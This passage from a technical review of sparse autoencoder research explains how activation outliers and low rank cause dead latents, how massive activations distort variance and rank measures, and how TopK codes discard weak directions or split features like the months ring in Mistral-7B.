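In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that latents can also die because a few entries of the activation vector have large values that are almost the same for every token. They trained TopK SAEs of identical design on language, vision, protein and genome models. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%, and the layers with high shares had these outlier entries. Because the entries hardly vary, they add little to the rank after centring.

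They can still decide which latents fire. If a latent has weights w, and the activations have mean μ, the latent's raw value for an activation x is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first part is the same for every token. If it is large and negative, no token can bring the latent above zero, and if it is large and positive, the latent is larger than the others on every token. Simon and colleagues measure the balance by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ is the vector of each entry's standard deviation.

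For random weights, the first part varies between latents in proportion to the length of μ, and the second varies between tokens in proportion to the length of σ. Over 100,000 tokens, the largest value of the second part is about 4.26 times its typical size. The share of latents that never get above zero is therefore about

Φ(−4.26/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share that never reach the top k is about Φ(t − 4.26/γ), where t depends on the fraction of latents that can be active and is 2.42 for k = 64 out of 8,192. AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, has a γ of about 15. The formulas then give 39% and 98%, and 98% of the latents were in fact dead before training began. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that never reached the top k.

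Training can in principle fix this, because the SAE has an offset b that can learn the mean, but b learns slowly. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead after two million steps. Initializing b at the centre of the activations avoids this delay. The next table shows the effect of this initialization before any training, for SAEs with 8,192 latents and k = 64. The last column adds whitening, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction.

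| Model and layer | Effective rank (% of width) | Dead, uncentred | Dead, centred | Dead, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1 (genomes), layer 14 | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| ESM3 (proteins), layer 1 | 1.44 | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| ModernBERT (text), layer 5 | 37.63 | 67.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 (text), layer 11 | 45.53 | 32.7% | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting a constant vector doesn't change the covariance matrix, so the rank in each row is the same before and after centring. Yet in ModernBERT, the share of dead latents fell from 67.5% to zero after centring. A high share of dead latents is therefore poor evidence of low rank when the activations are uncentred.

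Low rank alone can also kill latents, as it does in Evo1. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and most latents stayed dead after centring. Simon and colleagues then raised each eigenvalue to the power 1 − α, which makes the spectrum more even as α goes from 0 to 1. The share of dead latents fell steadily from 73% to zero at α ≈ 0.6. This is better causal evidence than the initialisation experiments of Wang and colleagues, because it changes the spectrum of the activations and holds the SAE fixed. But it covers one layer, before training, and that layer's activations have a far lower rank than Llama's attention outputs.

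They expect dead latents to become a problem when the effective rank is below about 2% of the width. They computed effective rank from the eigenvalues, which gives lower values than the singular-value version used for the 60% figure. Even by their measure, the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B are probably well above 2%, so it is unclear why SAEs trained on them had so many dead latents.

The mean may contribute there too. The SAE of Wang and colleagues takes uncentred activations as input, and its offsets start at zero. Projecting the latents onto the leading directions of the centred data also removes their response to any part of the mean outside those directions. A random subspace reduces the response to the mean and to the variation roughly equally, so the random control can't rule this out. One could test it by centring the attention outputs before comparing the two initialisations.

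The choice of centre also affects how many latents die. In one ModernBERT layer, Simon and colleagues found that 55% of latents were dead without centring, 89% after subtracting the mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median. A few tokens with very large activations had pulled the mean far from the typical token.

### One component with almost all the variance

Language models commonly have tokens, often the first in a text, at which a few entries of the residual stream take values far larger than anywhere else. These values, called massive activations, help create attention sinks, tokens that many attention heads focus on even though they carry little meaning. Delisle and Tan found that because of massive activations, the largest principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

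This makes the usual score for SAEs misleading. If the largest component holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs that component almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w).

The Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the largest component. That 33.0% is about 890 times the fraction of total variance they missed.

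Rank estimates suffer in the same way. Suppose that one component holds 99.9% of the variance in a layer of width 3,584, the width of Qwen-2.5-7B, and that the other directions share the rest equally:

| Measure | With the large component | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 3,584 | 3,583 |
| Effective rank | about 400 | 3,583 |
| Participation ratio | 1.0 | 3,583 |

The participation ratio is close to 1, as in GPT-2's final layer. But here the effective rank also falls by almost 90%, even though the other 3,583 directions are used equally.

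Wang and colleagues guarded against this by discarding vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average, so the problem probably doesn't affect their 60% and 90% figures. Simpler filters don't always work. Leaving out the first token reduced the largest component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For a set of public SAEs trained on Qwen models, discarding vectors more than five times as long as the median removed only about 0.8% of the data and brought the two error scores within about 3% of each other. A comparison between a TopK transformer and a dense one would need the same filter for both, because they might have different numbers of massive activations.

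*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies massive activations as the main reason representations seem to collapse into few directions in the middle layers. This may affect Eliasof's finding that the effective rank within a prompt dips there. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular, 99 of length 1 and one of length 100. The effective rank within the prompt, computed from the eigenvalues as Eliasof does, is about 1.1. Without the long vector it would be 98. So if the measurements include such tokens, part of the dip could come from one token per prompt rather than from narrowing among the others.

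TopK SAEs also use many latents for this single direction. If the component has value a, one latent pointing along it can reconstruct it with activation a. Two latents pointing 60° to either side of it can also reconstruct it, each with activation a, because their sideways parts cancel. Both solutions have the same TopK training loss, which depends only on the reconstruction and doesn't penalize the size of the activations. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 latents in each model that jointly reconstructed the component in this way, and almost none of them reappeared when they retrained the SAE from a different random initialization.

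With a small penalty on the total size of the activations, the share of GPT-2's 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 6% to 95%. The average number of active latents stayed close to 64, and the reconstruction was as good as before.

In three of the models, GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on the large component of tokens with massive activations. Removing that component before training freed those latents. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the number of latents that fired on at least about one token in 1,000 rose from 5,098 to 7,638 out of 14,336. A nearly one-dimensional signal can therefore take up dozens of latents in a TopK code and leave others almost unused.

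### What a TopK code leaves out

Even a perfect set of latents loses something when only k of them can be active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* works out what gets lost in a simplified model, in which each activation is

h = a·v + b·g.

Here v is one fixed direction, and g is a random Gaussian vector spread evenly over n other perpendicular directions, with an average squared length of 1. In the paper, this setup is meant to represent reasoning text, where v might stand for a recurring word such as "wait" and g for the many ways of wording the same argument. The SAE has one decoder column for each of the n + 1 directions, so any loss comes from sparsity alone.

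Theorem 3.1 concerns SAEs that penalise the total size of the latents, with strength λ, instead of using TopK. The part of b·g that survives has an expected squared length of at most

b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

When λ is a tenth of b, the bound is 48% of the original for n = 400 and less than a millionth of it for n = 10,000. The stable direction's coefficient shrinks by only λ/2, regardless of n.

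For TopK, the appendix proves the bound given earlier without its constants, as (k log n)/n. In full, the expected share of b·g that survives is at most

(k/n) × (2 log(2n) + 2),

which shrinks more slowly than the bound for the penalty but still goes to zero as n grows with k fixed. For n = 4,096 and k = 64 it gives 31%, well above the 12% that Gaussian data actually give. The stable direction survives in full whenever its coefficient is larger in absolute value than the k-th largest of the others.

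Consider a small example with k = 4. A stable direction has coefficient 3 in half of the inputs and 0 in the rest. Another 100 perpendicular directions each have coefficient 1 or −1, at random, in every input. The code keeps the four largest coefficients by absolute value and breaks ties at random. When the stable direction is present, the code keeps all of it, plus three of the other 100 coefficients. The stable direction then supplies 9 of the 109 units of squared length in the input but 9 of the 12 units in the reconstruction. (If the 100 coefficients were Gaussian, with the same average square, the three largest would hold nearly a fifth of their energy instead of 3%.)

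Over many inputs, the dimension counts with the mean removed are:

| Measure | Original activations | TopK reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 101 | 101 |
| Effective rank | 100.9 | 92.6 |
| Participation ratio | 99.5 | 6.4 |

The rank doesn't change, because TopK selects each of the 100 directions for some inputs. The participation ratio falls by more than 90%, because the reconstructions keep all the variance of the stable direction but only 3.5% of the variance of each of the others. A researcher who measured the SAE's output instead of the model's activations could therefore conclude that the model used about six directions when it used about 100.

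The theorem describes ideal codes, not how SAEs learn, but real SAEs do seem to neglect weak directions. Wang and colleagues compared two SAEs for attention outputs. One had about 10,400 live latents, and the other, which used the new initialisation, had about 25,500. In both SAEs, almost no latents pointed towards the weakest directions of the activations, and the error in those directions was nearly the same (0.00350 against 0.00334). The directions may be too weak for an SAE to learn from, or they may contain no separate features.

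The evidence on reasoning text is less direct. The paper tested latents that fired more on reasoning text than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each combination, inserting a few associated words into ordinary text also activated 45% to 90% of these latents. This fits the idea that sparse codes favour simple cues, but the experiments don't measure how much of the activations' variation the SAEs discarded.

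### One feature spread over many latents

The opposite can also happen, with a code that uses far more dimensions than the feature it describes. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a single feature that occupies D dimensions, with vectors of length t that point in a wide enough range of directions. They ask how many decoder columns an SAE needs to reconstruct every such vector to within an error ε, if at most j columns can be active for it. When j is less than D, the number is at least

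C × (t/ε)^((D − j)/j),

where C depends on D, j and the range of directions. When j is at least D, an ordinary set of D perpendicular columns is enough.

A feature that fills a circle in a plane is the simplest case, with D = 2 and j = 1. Each active column covers one line through the origin. With N evenly spaced lines, the worst error is t × sin(90°/N), so keeping the error within 10% takes 16 lines and keeping it within 1% takes 158. An SAE with a ReLU needs two latents per line, since a latent can't be negative. The reconstructions all lie in the plane, but each latent has its own axis in the latent vector, so at 10% error the latent vectors span 32 dimensions. TopK raised the rank of the hidden layer in the earlier circle example for the same reason.

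Mistral-7B represents the months on a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents of an existing SAE for this model that responded to the names of months. The 12 most important for representing the months supplied only 28% of the selected latents' total activation, so the feature was spread over many latents. Their subspace-aware SAE instead replaces single directions with small learned subspaces and selects a few of them for each input. Two of its eight selected subspaces supplied 67% of the total, and one alone contained the whole ring in calendar order. In tests on GPT-2, the subspace-aware SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately than an ordinary SAE of matched size.

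The theorem doesn't quite explain the splitting of the months. An SAE with k = 64 has enough active latents for the two dimensions of a ring, although all the other features in the activation share the same 64. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that a penalty on the size of the latents favours extra columns even when two are enough, but they note that this result doesn't carry over to TopK. The argument that small features must be split is therefore weaker for TopK itself than for SAEs with such a penalty.

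The two theorems are compatible because they hold different things fixed. The first, for the model of reasoning text, gives how much variation gets through an SAE with one latent per direction, while the second, for the model of a single feature, gives how many latents are needed to reach a fixed error. The exponent in the second theorem determines how quickly that number grows as the error shrinks. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error only doubles the minimum number of latents, and an SAE can be large enough to split the feature. For variation spread over 4,096 dimensions with 64 active latents, the exponent is 63, so halving the error multiplies the minimum by about 9 × 10¹⁸. No SAE can be that large, so it has to discard most of the variation.

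Neither theorem describes the model's own representations. For example, the months in Mistral-7B lie on a two-dimensional ring whether an SAE represents them with dozens of latents or with a single group.
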